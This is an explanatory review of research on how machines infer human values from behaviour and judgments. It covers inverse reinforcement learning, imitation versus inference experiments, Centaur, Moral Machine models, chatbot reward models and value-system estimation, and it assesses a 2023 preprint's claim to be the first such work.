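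Better demonstrations can reduce the uncertainty. Earlier work showed that rewards can transfer to new environments if the expert has given demonstrations in environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which demonstrations to collect. The method first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward reliably, then requests demonstrations wherever they would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward, and the number required in theory doesn't grow with the number of available environments. In the kitchen, this would mean watching the cook with the onion store in several places, chosen for what her actions would reveal about her.

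This work supports inferring rewards only if the inferred reward is close enough to the true one and the machine knows how the new environment works. Most of the evidence concerns rewards for particular tasks, although Oliveira and colleagues ran transfer tests on their kitchen-game agents.

### When people copy and when they infer

People learning from each other can also either infer values or copy actions. In the slot-machine experiment by Collette and colleagues, participants watched players with similar or different tastes in food make 100 choices each, and made 50 themselves. The results strongly favoured inference over copying. Models of both strategies predicted choices of the best and worst machines reasonably well. The models differed most over the middle-ranking machine after participants had watched the player with different tastes. Some participants chose it much more often than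 others, and the inference model captured this variation far better.

Brain scans supported the same conclusion. While participants watched a player choose, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how good the machine was by the player's tastes, not the participant's. Participants with a stronger signal for the dissimilar player tended to do better on the task, with a moderate correlation of 0.39.

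In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) made copying more useful. Their slot machines paid out green, blue or red tokens, and the colours on each machine showed the chances of each. Only one colour was valuable at a time, and the valuable colour changed without warning. Participants watched a partner who knew which colour was valuable on two-thirds of trials, and chose for themselves on the rest.

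One machine was unavailable on every trial, and the researchers changed which one so that they could tell the two strategies apart. Someone who copied would choose whichever machine the partner had chosen most often in recent trials, while someone who had inferred the valuable colour would choose the available machine most likely to pay out that colour, even if the partner had not been choosing it.

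Thirty people took part in the first study and another thirty in a replication, for which the researchers registered their methods in advance. They fitted each model to some participants and used it to predict the choices of others:

| Model | Correct predictions, first study | Correct predictions, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only (best version) | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Inference only (best version) | 68.3% | 67.9% |
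| A mixture that favours the more reliable strategy | 76.5% | 74.9% |

Copying alone predicted choices slightly better than inference alone, although inference did better on a second measure of fit. The mixture did better than either. In the first study, its average weight on inference was 0.60 when the valuable colour changed often and the machines made it easy to identify. The weight fell to 0.47 when the colour rarely changed and the machines looked more alike. In the replication, the weights were 0.55 and 0.43. The published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), also concludes that people shift towards whichever strategy is more reliable at the time.

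The two experiments probably had different results because copying was more useful in one than in the other. Copying a partner who wants the same token as you is useful while the valuable colour stays the same, especially when it is hard to tell what they want, but copying a player with opposite tastes is not. These results support inference when the goal is easy to read and the right action keeps changing, and copying when the goal is hard to read and the right action stays the same. Neither experiment tested whether people can infer broader values, such as how much someone cares about fairness.

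### Imitation on a large scale

Language models provide the strongest case for imitation. Developers first train them to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in human-written text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) describes how this kind of learning corresponds to behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. The paper is about a later stage, when developers train the model on example answers, but the first stage also trains it to predict what a person wrote next.

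A clone of this kind might come to represent people's aims without being explicitly trained to. Suppose one person writes a job reference to help a friend, and another writes one to warn an employer tactfully. They will choose different words throughout. A model that picks up the writer's aim early will predict the rest of the letter better, so training for accurate prediction also encourages the model to represent aims. Accurate prediction doesn't prove that it does, though, because the tactful letter may also contain stock phrases that make the next words predictable.

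Learning about minds in this way can take a lot of data. Cuzzolin and colleagues discuss a neural network that learned to predict simple agents and passed a test of whether it recognised an agent's false belief. It needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby learning at the same rate would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Developers of language models have far more text than that, so inefficiency may matter less to them.

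Representing people's values is also different from acting on a particular set of them. Sun shows that the usual imitation objective pushes a model to give some probability to everything the demonstrators did. A model trained on letters by kind people and cruel people therefore learns to write both sorts. It might represent each writer's values in detail, but its training would not determine whose values it should follow.

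### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is the best-known attempt to apply this approach to human choices. Binz and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. They trained it to predict what each participant chose, so Centaur is a behavioural clone of people in laboratories.

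In almost every experiment, the fine-tuned model predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than both the original Llama and the models psychologists had designed for that task. When it played a gambling task itself, it reproduced both the average behaviour of the population and the spread of strategies across it. It failed to predict non-human behaviour, which suggests that it had learned something specific to people.

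Binz and colleagues saw this as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it leads away from one, towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing people's behaviour is evidence of sharing their mental processes. Musslick, Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur could stand in for a human participant. It predicted people's next choices well, but when it made a series of choices itself, its behaviour diverged from theirs. Predicting is easier in one respect, because the model is given the person's actual choice after each step, so its errors don't carry over into later predictions.

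Other critics tested whether Centaur relies on shortcuts. People often repeat themselves, so a model can predict many choices from earlier ones without considering the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) discusses two such tests, one by Xie and Zhu and one by Liu and Ding. The two teams reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when it saw only the participant's earlier choices, or when it saw no task instructions. Each test covered just four experiments.

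Oh and Gobet ran a broader version on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained as they removed information:

| What the model saw | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| The full record | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Earlier choices, with placeholders for what participants saw and were told | −12% |
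| Earlier choices only | −26% |

A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing. The shortcut Xie and Zhu found worked on two of the experiments, but not on average. The models relied mainly on what participants had seen and the feedback they had received.

A second test shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, the order carried no information, and shuffling it barely changed the models' predictions. Shuffling did change the predictions in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

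These tests are good evidence against the simplest shortcuts, but they don't show that the models captured why people chose as they did. A kitchen clone that takes the cost of an onion as an input also uses relevant information, yet it contains no model of what the cook wants. A more direct test would change what participants were trying to achieve, keep everything else the same, and check whether the predictions changed in the same way as people's choices. Oh and Gobet say that the models explain nothing about how people make a choice. They recommend using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see how much predictable behaviour their own theories miss.

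Oh and Gobet's results on new experiments bear more directly on generalisation. On familiar experiments with new participants, size hardly mattered. The eight models typically gave a probability of 58% to 60% to the choice a person made. (These figures are geometric means, converted from the paper's error scores.) On 18 experiments outside the training data, the range was 36% to 45%, and larger models did clearly better. All fourteen models that Oh and Gobet trained beat the best language model without this training on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Some of the trained models were very small and the untrained one was large, so this doesn't show that the training made them worse. But it does show that success at predicting new people in a familiar task is a poor guide to success in a new task.

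### From one task to another

Psych-101 also doesn't follow the same person from one experiment to the next, so it can't show whether someone who shares in one task is also generous in another. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data that can, by having each participant do six of twelve tasks. The twelve tasks covered learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, finding patterns, and dividing money or cooperating with others. They then trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another.

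The model did use information about the individual. In the social tasks, it typically gave the person's recorded choice a probability of 34.5% when it had their behaviour from another task, 32.7% when it had someone else's, and 32.5% when it had none. For choices involving risk and delay, the corresponding figures were 45%, 42% and 41%. So people's behaviour in one task helps slightly to predict what they do in another.

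The gains were less consistent on the twelve tasks that the researchers left out of training. Cross-Centaur beat their own smaller version of Centaur on nine of them but did worse on three. One of those three measures how much people care about their own payoff compared with someone else's, and it is the closest of the twelve to the question about the cook.

Asano and colleagues also checked whether they could read a person's tendencies from the model's internal states. Their training made attitudes to risk and delay considerably easier to read when the model had seen a related task. But when it had seen only non-social tasks, social tendencies were no easier to read than in the original language model.

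## Had AI research tried to uncover human value systems before?

Most of the systems described so far learned what people want in one kind of task. In their December 2023 preprint, Oliveira and colleagues wrote that they were "not aware of any AI research on uncovering the internal 'value systems'" of human behaviour, particularly on learning a culture's moral codes by observing what people do. In the abstract, they called their results, to their knowledge, "the first demonstration" that AI agents could continually learn values and norms from people.

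Any earlier attempt to infer people's values from their choices would contradict the general claim that AI research had not tried to uncover human value systems. The part about moral codes is harder to contradict, because a counterexample would need evidence of what people in a particular culture did, not what they said was right.

The sentence does not appear in the version that the journal PLOS One published in December 2025. Oliveira and colleagues instead write that researchers have more recently used IRL to learn human value systems in specific contexts such as route choice, and have proposed methods with several objectives for aligning AI with human values. Two of the five works they cite for this were already available when the preprint came out: a 2016 paper on cooperative IRL, in which a machine learns a person's reward function while working with them, and a 2022 paper on IRL with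 several objectives. The abstract now calls the results a "proof-of-concept demonstration", and the title refers to "altruistic cultural values" where the preprint had "human value systems".

If learning preferences about routes counts as learning a value system, AI research had tried to do this by 2008, when Ziebart's group inferred taxi drivers' preferences from their journeys. Much of the inverse reinforcement learning research on driving and robotics would count too. The more recent route-choice work differs mainly in starting from named values, an approach researchers developed further in 2025 and 2026.

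Three earlier studies, from 2012, 2017 and 2018, bear more directly on the claim, but neither version cites them. All three inferred how much weight people give to other people's interests or to moral principles.

### Learning principles instead of copying behaviour

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) asked how children learn to weigh different people's interests. Some societies regard giving a job to a relative as corruption, others as an obligation. A child sees only a few noisy examples of how adults make such choices, but has to deal with people and situations those adults never faced. The researchers therefore proposed that children learn "values on abstract moral principles rather than behavioral imitation".

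The model starts with a selfish agent, whose utility is simply her own welfare. It then adds the welfare of other people:

utility = (1 − γ) × her own welfare + γ × (the sum of α × welfare over everyone else)

Here γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much she cares about others relative to herself, and α is the weight she gives to a particular person. The paper calls this utility recursive because one person's utility includes the utilities of others.

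The model calculates each α from six principles instead of treating it as a separate number, so how the cook treats her neighbour is evidence of how she would treat a stranger. The principles are self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity between two people who help each other, and indirect reciprocity among members of a wider cooperative community. Each has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The value of γ is 1 minus the weight on self. For another person, α is the sum of the weights on the principles that apply to them, plus a term for any special attachment.

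Suppose the cook gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.3 to kin, 0.1 to her in-group, 0.1 to all people and nothing to reciprocity. As in the earlier example, passing an onion costs her 4 seconds and saves the other cook 10. (All these numbers are invented.)

| The other cook | α | Worth of passing | Chance that she passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 0.1 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = −1.5 | 18% |
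| A colleague from her in-group | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = −1 | 27% |
| Her brother, also in her in-group | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 | 62% |

The last column uses the noisily rational choice rule with a consistency coefficient of 1. An observer who has worked out the cook's weights can also predict how she will treat a cousin on his first day in the kitchen. A clone could do this only if its inputs included who was related to whom and its demonstrations included enough relatives.

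### Learning about a group and its members together

To get from choices back to weights, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use Bayes' rule, as in the inverse planning described earlier. What they add is a prior for the whole group:

a person's weights ~ Normal(average weights in their group, variation within the group)

The symbol ~ means "come from the distribution". The observer doesn't know the group's average beforehand, so it infers the average and each person's weights at the same time. If five cooks from the same town all put family first, the observer will expect a sixth to do so before seeing her choose. If she then treats everyone alike, the observer changes its estimate of her and, to a lesser extent, of the town. The paper treats the group's average as the group's moral norms, so the model learns a moral code from the people who hold it.

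The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated agents in two equal groups. In some decisions, an agent could give up welfare so that another agent would gain more. In others, it chose which of two agents should benefit. The amounts varied at random, so no two decisions were exactly alike. The researchers told the learner who was related to whom and who belonged to which group, but it had to infer the reciprocal relationships. It also observed its own relatives and group far more than outsiders, as a child would.

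The researchers looked at what the learner had inferred after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. It quickly learned the weights of its relatives and its own group, but remained much less certain about the other group. It also quickly identified the members of the wider cooperative community. Reciprocal ties between individuals took longer to learn and led to more mistakes because they were rare.

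These results show that the method can recover weights from indirect evidence, provided people choose in the way the model assumes. The simulated agents did, because the researchers generated their choices from that model. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether real people weigh these six principles, or whether the method would work on their choices. It also didn't test whether the learner could tell two moral codes apart, because the two groups had similar values.

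### From inferring values to adopting them

Knowing other people's values doesn't determine which values a learner should adopt. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest two processes. In external alignment, learners move their own weights towards those of the people they value, starting with their caregivers. In internal alignment, they change their weights to fit their feelings about particular people. For example, a father who regards gay people as outsiders may give less weight to the boundary between the groups after learning that his own child is gay.

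The researchers simulated both processes over several generations, starting with agents who cared mostly about their relatives and their own group. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial principles predominated after three generations. When agents were more likely to become attached to those they met most often, this took about ten. Without internal alignment, there was almost no change, however many attachments the agents formed. If people only took on the values of those they already valued, their society would mix its existing values without producing new ones.

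The paper appeared in *Cognition*, a psychology journal, which may explain why AI researchers overlooked it. But it lists value alignment among its keywords, and it ends by proposing that engineers could build machines that learn values the way the model describes.

### Real answers to invented dilemmas

A year later, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2018) applied a similar model to real people's answers in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They described their work as a step towards ethical AI. The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults.

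The model breaks each character into features. A female doctor, for instance, counts as both female and a doctor. Each respondent has a weight for each of 18 features, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum of the features of those who survive. The noisily rational rule turns the difference in value between swerving and staying into the chance that the respondent chooses to swerve.

As in the 2017 model, each person's weights vary around a group average. This version also learns which weights are correlated, so if a group cares a lot about infants, the model can predict that the group also cares about pregnant women.

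Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had each judged at least 13 dilemmas. They drew samples of between 4 and 128 people, trained the models on each person's first eight judgments and tested them on the other five. They compared their model with three simpler ones:

| Model | What the weights apply to | How people's weights are related |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Characters | Everyone has the same weights |
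| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | Everyone has the same weights |
| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | Each person has their own, unrelated to anyone else's |
| Full model | Abstract features | Each person has their own, varying around a group average |

The full model predicted the remaining judgments better than the benchmarks did. Benchmark 2 did better than Benchmark 1, so describing the characters by their features helped. Adding people to the sample improved every model except Benchmark 3, which can't use one person's answers to learn about another. This is a serious handicap because the data for each person consist of eight choices between two options, far too few to determine 18 weights. The group average makes up for some of the missing evidence.

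Response times gave some independent support for the model. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to a half, as one would expect if it had correctly identified which choices people found difficult.

The study inferred explicit moral weights from real people, which contradicts the general part of the 2023 claim unless one excludes stated judgments. But visitors to the Moral Machine give up nothing by saying that a car should spare the pedestrians. Their answers are like the cook's opinion on whether people ought to share onions, whereas a recording of the kitchen shows what she does when sharing slows her down. Opinions do have an advantage for learning a moral code, because people don't always live up to the code they hold.

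Kim and colleagues also estimated a group norm from 99 Danish respondents, but they did not compare it with another country's. They left it to future research to test whether weights learned from car accidents would predict judgments about anything else.

### Culture-specific weights in a bargaining game

The oldest of the three studies is also the closest to the one that Oliveira's group called a first. In *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2012) used IRL to learn separate weights for the United States, Japan, Israel and the former Yugoslavia. Their test case was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum ($100 in this study) and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

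A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would keep almost everything. People don't usually play like this. An earlier experiment had found that offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel.

Such differences have at least two possible explanations. People in one country might care more about fairness, or they might care only about money but expect others there to reject low offers. To separate these explanations, Nouri and colleagues trained three kinds of player against simulated opponents from each country. One had a random reward function and another was rewarded only for money. For the third, they used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to learn weights on features such as the player's own gain, the other player's gain, the smaller of the two gains and the ratio between them. The money-only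 player could learn which offers each country's simulated responders would reject, so it should have matched the human results if expectations fully explained the differences.

Players using the learned weights matched human behaviour more closely than those using the money-only or random reward. The researchers measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero means a perfect match. For proposers in Japan, the divergence was 0.74 with the learned weights, 4.86 with the money-only reward and 4.01 with the random one. The learned weights also gave the closest match for responders and in the other three countries.

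In most cases, a country's own weights fitted its data better than other countries' weights did. But Japanese weights reproduced Israeli offers better than Israeli weights did, which counts against the idea that each set of weights captures a distinct culture.

The results are weaker evidence about values than they may appear. The researchers fitted the learned weights to the same data they used for the comparison, but did not fit the two baselines to it. Each feature also combined an outcome with an action, such as gaining at least $50 after offering $40. Rewarding that combination can favour the $40 offer directly, so the system could reproduce a country's usual offers without identifying why people make them.

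The system learned from simulated players rather than individual people. The researchers built these players from published figures for the first and last rounds of the earlier experiment, and estimated the rounds in between. They suggested that the learned reward functions could apply to other problems. The title of the journal version, *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters* (2014), continues "multi-attribute decision-making based on culture-specific values", so the researchers clearly regarded their work as being about values.

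That article also describes an attempt to set the weights by hand, using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national cultures. The resulting characters didn't always behave realistically, which was one reason for learning the weights from data.

AI researchers had been studying people's motives in games for even longer. *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2004) used machine learning to model the social factors that affect how people play and to predict how they react to another player's actions. *A cultural sensitive agent for human-computer negotiation* predicted how people from different cultures would respond to offers and whether they would keep their agreements. An agent can make such predictions without modelling why people keep their agreements.

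### Large collections of moral judgments

The Moral Machine eventually collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. With so much data, researchers can look for moral principles they hadn't thought of, which addresses the problem of designers leaving out an important feature. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used about 15 million of the decisions to develop a method for finding such principles in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*.

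The researchers started with a simple model that gave each character a value and penalised swerving and saving people who were crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable parameters, compared with the simple model's 22. The simple model predicted better when data were scarce, but the network overtook it as the dataset grew. Its lead suggested that people were following principles that the simple model lacked.

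To find those principles, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where the simple model disagreed with the network, rather than the answers the simple model predicted worst, because the largest errors may come from faults in the data. In one dilemma, more than 99% of 649 participants had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. Both the simple model and the network predicted the opposite. Comparing the two models led the researchers to add principles about differences between the two groups of pedestrians, such as their age or sex, which closed much of the gap. They also identified three subtler effects, including one they called "criminal dehumanization", and confirmed them in new experiments whose methods they had registered in advance.

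Other researchers train a network to predict the judgments and then examine what it has learned. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), Goel, Das and Chopra describe a small network that predicted 77% of Moral Machine decisions in dilemmas it had not seen. Having a pregnant woman in a group raised the network's preference for saving that group by about 12 percentage points, while having a criminal in it lowered the preference by about 10. This is behavioural cloning applied to judgments. It can reveal a ranking of whom people would save, but the ranking pools all respondents, whatever their culture.

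Datasets of written scenarios cover more of everyday morality. ETHICS, from 2021, includes questions about justice, virtue, duty and common-sense morality. Social Chemistry 101, from 2020, pairs about 100,000 situations with short "rules of thumb" about how to behave. Delphi, a 2021 system, learned from people's judgments of situations described in words. The 2023 preprint contrasts both Delphi and the Moral Machine with its own approach of learning from what people do, as a child might. Its claim to be first therefore depends heavily on the difference between learning from judgments and learning from actions.

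Researchers have also used stories. *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories* (Nahian, 2023) trained models on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip that contrasts bad behaviour with good. The models learned to tell whether a described or pictured action was socially acceptable, and which norm it involved. Nahian then used their judgements as a second reward for agents playing text-based games, alongside the reward for completing the task. The agents were effective, and people saw their behaviour as more acceptable. What the models learned from comics therefore carried over to games, but the comics were fiction written to teach these lessons.

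*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) used a form of inverse planning to try to separate norms from personal desires as causes of what people do, which none of the projects above attempted.

### Reward models in chatbots

By 2023, developers were using human preferences to train commercial chatbots. They usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a network that scores each answer, using the noisily rational rule with answers in place of actions. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

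This can reasonably be called value learning, because the reward model infers a hidden standard from people's choices and can apply it to questions whose answers nobody has compared. The model may learn preferences for honesty or kindness that the developers never wrote down.

But a single score doesn't show how much each of those preferences contributed. An answer might score highly because it is honest, polite or long. The people comparing answers may also be following the company's instructions, in which case the scores partly reflect the company's values.

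Combining everyone's choices also hides disagreements. Suppose half the raters come from a culture that prefers blunt advice and half from one that prefers tactful advice, and each group always chooses accordingly. The blunt answer is chosen 50% of the time, so the two answers get equal scores, as they would if nobody cared about tact. A reward model that was given each rater's group could learn the difference, but the basic method doesn't include that information.

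### What was missing in 2023

The table compares these lines of work with the experiment in the 2023 preprint.

| Work | Behaviour or judgments | Source of the data | Explicit values | Cultural groups compared | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziebart's taxi study, 2008 | Behaviour | Real people | No, only preferences about roads | No | Only to new trips in the same city |
| Nouri and colleagues, 2012 | Behaviour | Simulated players based on human results | Yes, weights on each player's gains and how they compare | Yes, four countries | No |
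| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2017 | Both | Simulated agents | Yes, weights on six principles | No, two groups with similar values | No |
| Kim and colleagues, 2018 | Judgments | Real people | Yes, weights on 18 features | No | Only to new dilemmas of the same kind |
| Nahian, 2023 | Judgments of fictional behaviour | Comic strips and human labels | Norms, without personal weights | No | Yes, from comics to text-based games |
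| Typical chatbot reward models | Judgments | Real people | No, a single score | Not usually | Yes, to new questions |
| Oliveira and colleagues, 2023 | Behaviour | Real people | Partly, rewards for features of a game | Yes, two groups | Yes, to new layouts of the same game |

AI researchers had tried to uncover human value systems before, so the general claim that nobody had was wrong. The preprint did three things that no earlier work in the table had combined. It recorded real people from different cultural groups, inferred a reward function for each group from their actions, and tested it in a new situation, though only for one kind of altruistic act in a video game. Nouri's group came closest in 2012, but used only simulated players and didn't test the weights outside the Ultimatum Game.

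## Can a machine learn named values and how much each person weighs them?

An ordinary inferred reward function, like a chatbot's reward model, produces a single score that doesn't show which values contributed to it. Researchers at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid, mainly Andrés Holgado-Sánchez, Holger Billhardt, Alberto Fernández and Sascha Ossowski, have tried to keep the values separate. They give each named value its own reward function and describe a person's value system as a set of weights over those functions. The machine has to learn both the reward functions and the weights.

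If a machine could learn named values and how much each person weighs them, people could inspect the weights and object to them, which is hard to do with a single score. Once the machine had learned what fairness means in a kitchen, it would also only need to learn new weights for the next cook.

### Where the list of values comes from

In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) divide value inference into three steps. Value identification finds which values matter in a particular setting. Value system estimation works out how much each person cares about each value. Value system aggregation combines the results for a group. The Madrid researchers concentrate on estimation and add the task of learning what each value means in the setting.

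These methods assume that someone has already listed the values. The machine then has to explain every choice by something on the list, as with any method whose designers choose the features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reply that other methods can supply the list, such as conversations with the people affected or analysis of what they write. Liscio and colleagues, however, argue that general lists of human values aren't specific enough for practical use, and that even a method designed to find values for a specific setting left the work to a small group of experts.

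### Two routes and two values

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain their model with a driver who can go through the city or take the highway. The city route is slightly faster but burns more fuel in traffic. Each route gets a score for each value, and the scores are negative because they represent costs:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
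| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4 |

The first two columns of scores are the value grounding, which measures what each named value amounts to in this domain. The weights of 2 and 1 are the driver's value system. She takes the highway because its fuel advantage outweighs its small time disadvantage, even though efficiency matters more to her and the city route is more efficient.

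Her choice reveals only a range of possible weights. With these scores, any driver who weighs efficiency less than about 2.67 times as heavily as sustainability would take the highway. The machine needs data on her choices between many different routes to narrow that range.

The weights also depend on the units. If we measure time in units half as long, the efficiency scores double to −3.6 and −4.2, although neither route has changed. With weights of 2 and 1, the city route now scores −9.2 and the highway −9.6, so the model predicts the wrong route. We have to lower the weight on efficiency from 2 to 1 to describe the same driver. A statement like "she cares twice as much about efficiency" therefore has a definite meaning only if the units of both values are fixed.

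Adding up weighted scores also assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a lack of another. This doesn't fit a cook who treats sharing as a duty and would pass the onion however long it took. The model doesn't allow negative weights either, so it can't describe someone who opposes a value. The researchers acknowledge these limits but keep the weighted sum because people can interpret it much more easily than a neural network that combines the values more flexibly.

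### Learning what a value means

Watching people choose is a poor way to learn a value grounding. Suppose someone always picks the most efficient of three routes. Her choices don't show which of the other two is more efficient, and that matters because a driver who also cares about fuel might take one of them.

The method therefore uses comparisons. An expert looks at two routes, considers one value at a time, and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how much better route A is than route B:

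y = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

The formula is the same as the noisily rational rule, but y measures a degree of preference, not a probability. For the city route against the highway, y is 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. A separate neural network for each value learns route scores that reproduce these numbers. If a network reproduces them perfectly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the routes, its scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect choices between routes.

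The degree of preference matters because the machine next uses the score gaps to infer how much weight a driver gives each value. If the expert reported only that the city route is more efficient, a gap of 3 between the routes' efficiency scores would fit as well as the true gap of 0.3. With a gap of 0.3, a driver who takes the highway may weigh efficiency up to 2.67 times as heavily as sustainability. With a gap of 3, the same choice would imply that she weighs it at most 0.27 times as heavily, so the machine would conclude that she cares much more about sustainability than efficiency.

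Few people could say that one route beats another by 0.57. The researchers suggest that people could instead rate each route on a scale, and the machine could calculate y from the ratings. The units would then depend on the length of the scale, since a ten-point scale allows bigger gaps than a five-point one.

This step also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give fairness as a counterexample, because it can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Suppose two cooks care equally about fairness, but only one thinks it requires helping a neighbour who never helps back. A machine that has learned fairness as equal work will conclude that the other cook cares less about fairness, when he only defines it differently.

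The researchers reply that people in some fields, such as medicine, largely agree on what values like patient autonomy mean, and that comparing how much people weigh a value requires them to mean the same thing by it. They accept that this assumption of shared meaning may fail in multicultural societies, where a machine would most need to distinguish differences in meaning from differences in weight.

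### Two simulated tests

Once each value has a reward function, the machine uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn how much a person weighs each value, with the values replacing the usual features. In February 2026, the researchers published tests of both steps in two simulated worlds.

One simulated world had a firefighter in a burning high-rise, with 1,200 possible situations and seven actions. Its two values were professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible above all else. Evacuating people serves proximity, but it may be unprofessional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. The other world used 714 segments of Shanghai's road network. Its three values were sustainability, measured by fuel use; comfort, measured by a discomfort score that was higher on faster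 roads; and efficiency, measured by travel time.

To test the groundings, the researchers combined the learned values with various weights and checked whether the result favoured the same one of two random courses of action as the true values did. They then tested the complete value systems in the same way:

| | Firefighter | Road network |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared in training | 10,000 | 7,000 |
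| Correct preferences with the learned grounding | Over 98% | 100% |
| Correct preferences with the learned grounding and weights | Over 99% | At least 95% |

In the firefighter world, the learned weights were almost exactly right. For an agent with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the machine learned 0.401 and 0.601. In the road network, the learned weights could be quite wrong. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the machine inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Even so, the machine's routes matched the driver's perfectly, apart from ties.

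Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also tend to save fuel, so several combinations of weights lead to the same routes. This error in the weights hardly affects predictions of where the driver will go in this network, but it matters a great deal for judging whether he cares about the environment or predicting what he would do where the fast road uses more fuel.

The researchers built the algorithms' assumptions into the simulated agents, so the high scores show that the algorithms can recover value systems when those assumptions hold. All the agents shared one value grounding and chose by a weighted sum, and the comparisons contained no human error. For the second step, the researchers also gave the algorithm each agent's complete policy, whereas a real application would have only a limited set of demonstrations.

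### Do people choose by their values?

The model assumes that people choose according to their values and consider anything else only to break ties. But a driver may take the highway out of habit, or because a passenger asked her to. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to describe how people think, as long as it represents the results of their thinking precisely enough, and they plan to test whether it does. They also suggest that it could become part of a broader model of human behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to predict choices, but a model can predict someone's choices correctly and still be wrong about her value system.

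Liscio and colleagues doubt that actions alone are enough to infer people's values. They also doubt questionnaires, because people give incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't reflect what they do in real life. They propose that machines should use both people's actions and the reasons people give for them, and help people reflect when the results look wrong.

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tried combining people's choices with the reasons they gave for them. Their data came from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policy options. Of these participants, 876 wrote a total of 3,229 explanations for their choices.

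People's choices can conflict with their explanations. Someone might support a subsidy for solar panels, which the researchers associate with sustainability, but write only about saving money. An estimate based only on the choice would include sustainability among that person's values. The researchers compared five methods, three of which combined choices with explanations and gave priority to the explanations when the two conflicted. Prioritising the explanations in these cases brought the estimates closer to human evaluators' judgements.

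This is evidence against relying on choices alone, though the evaluators were also judging people's values from the outside. The researchers assumed that when people deliberate about their values, those values appear in the reasons they give. They chose not to model moral choices driven by intuition, where the stated reason may come after the choice.

Liscio and colleagues also proposed first questioning the people whose choices and explanations conflicted most. They tested this using existing labels for the explanations, without going back to the participants, and the method did about as well as standard ways of deciding whom to ask.

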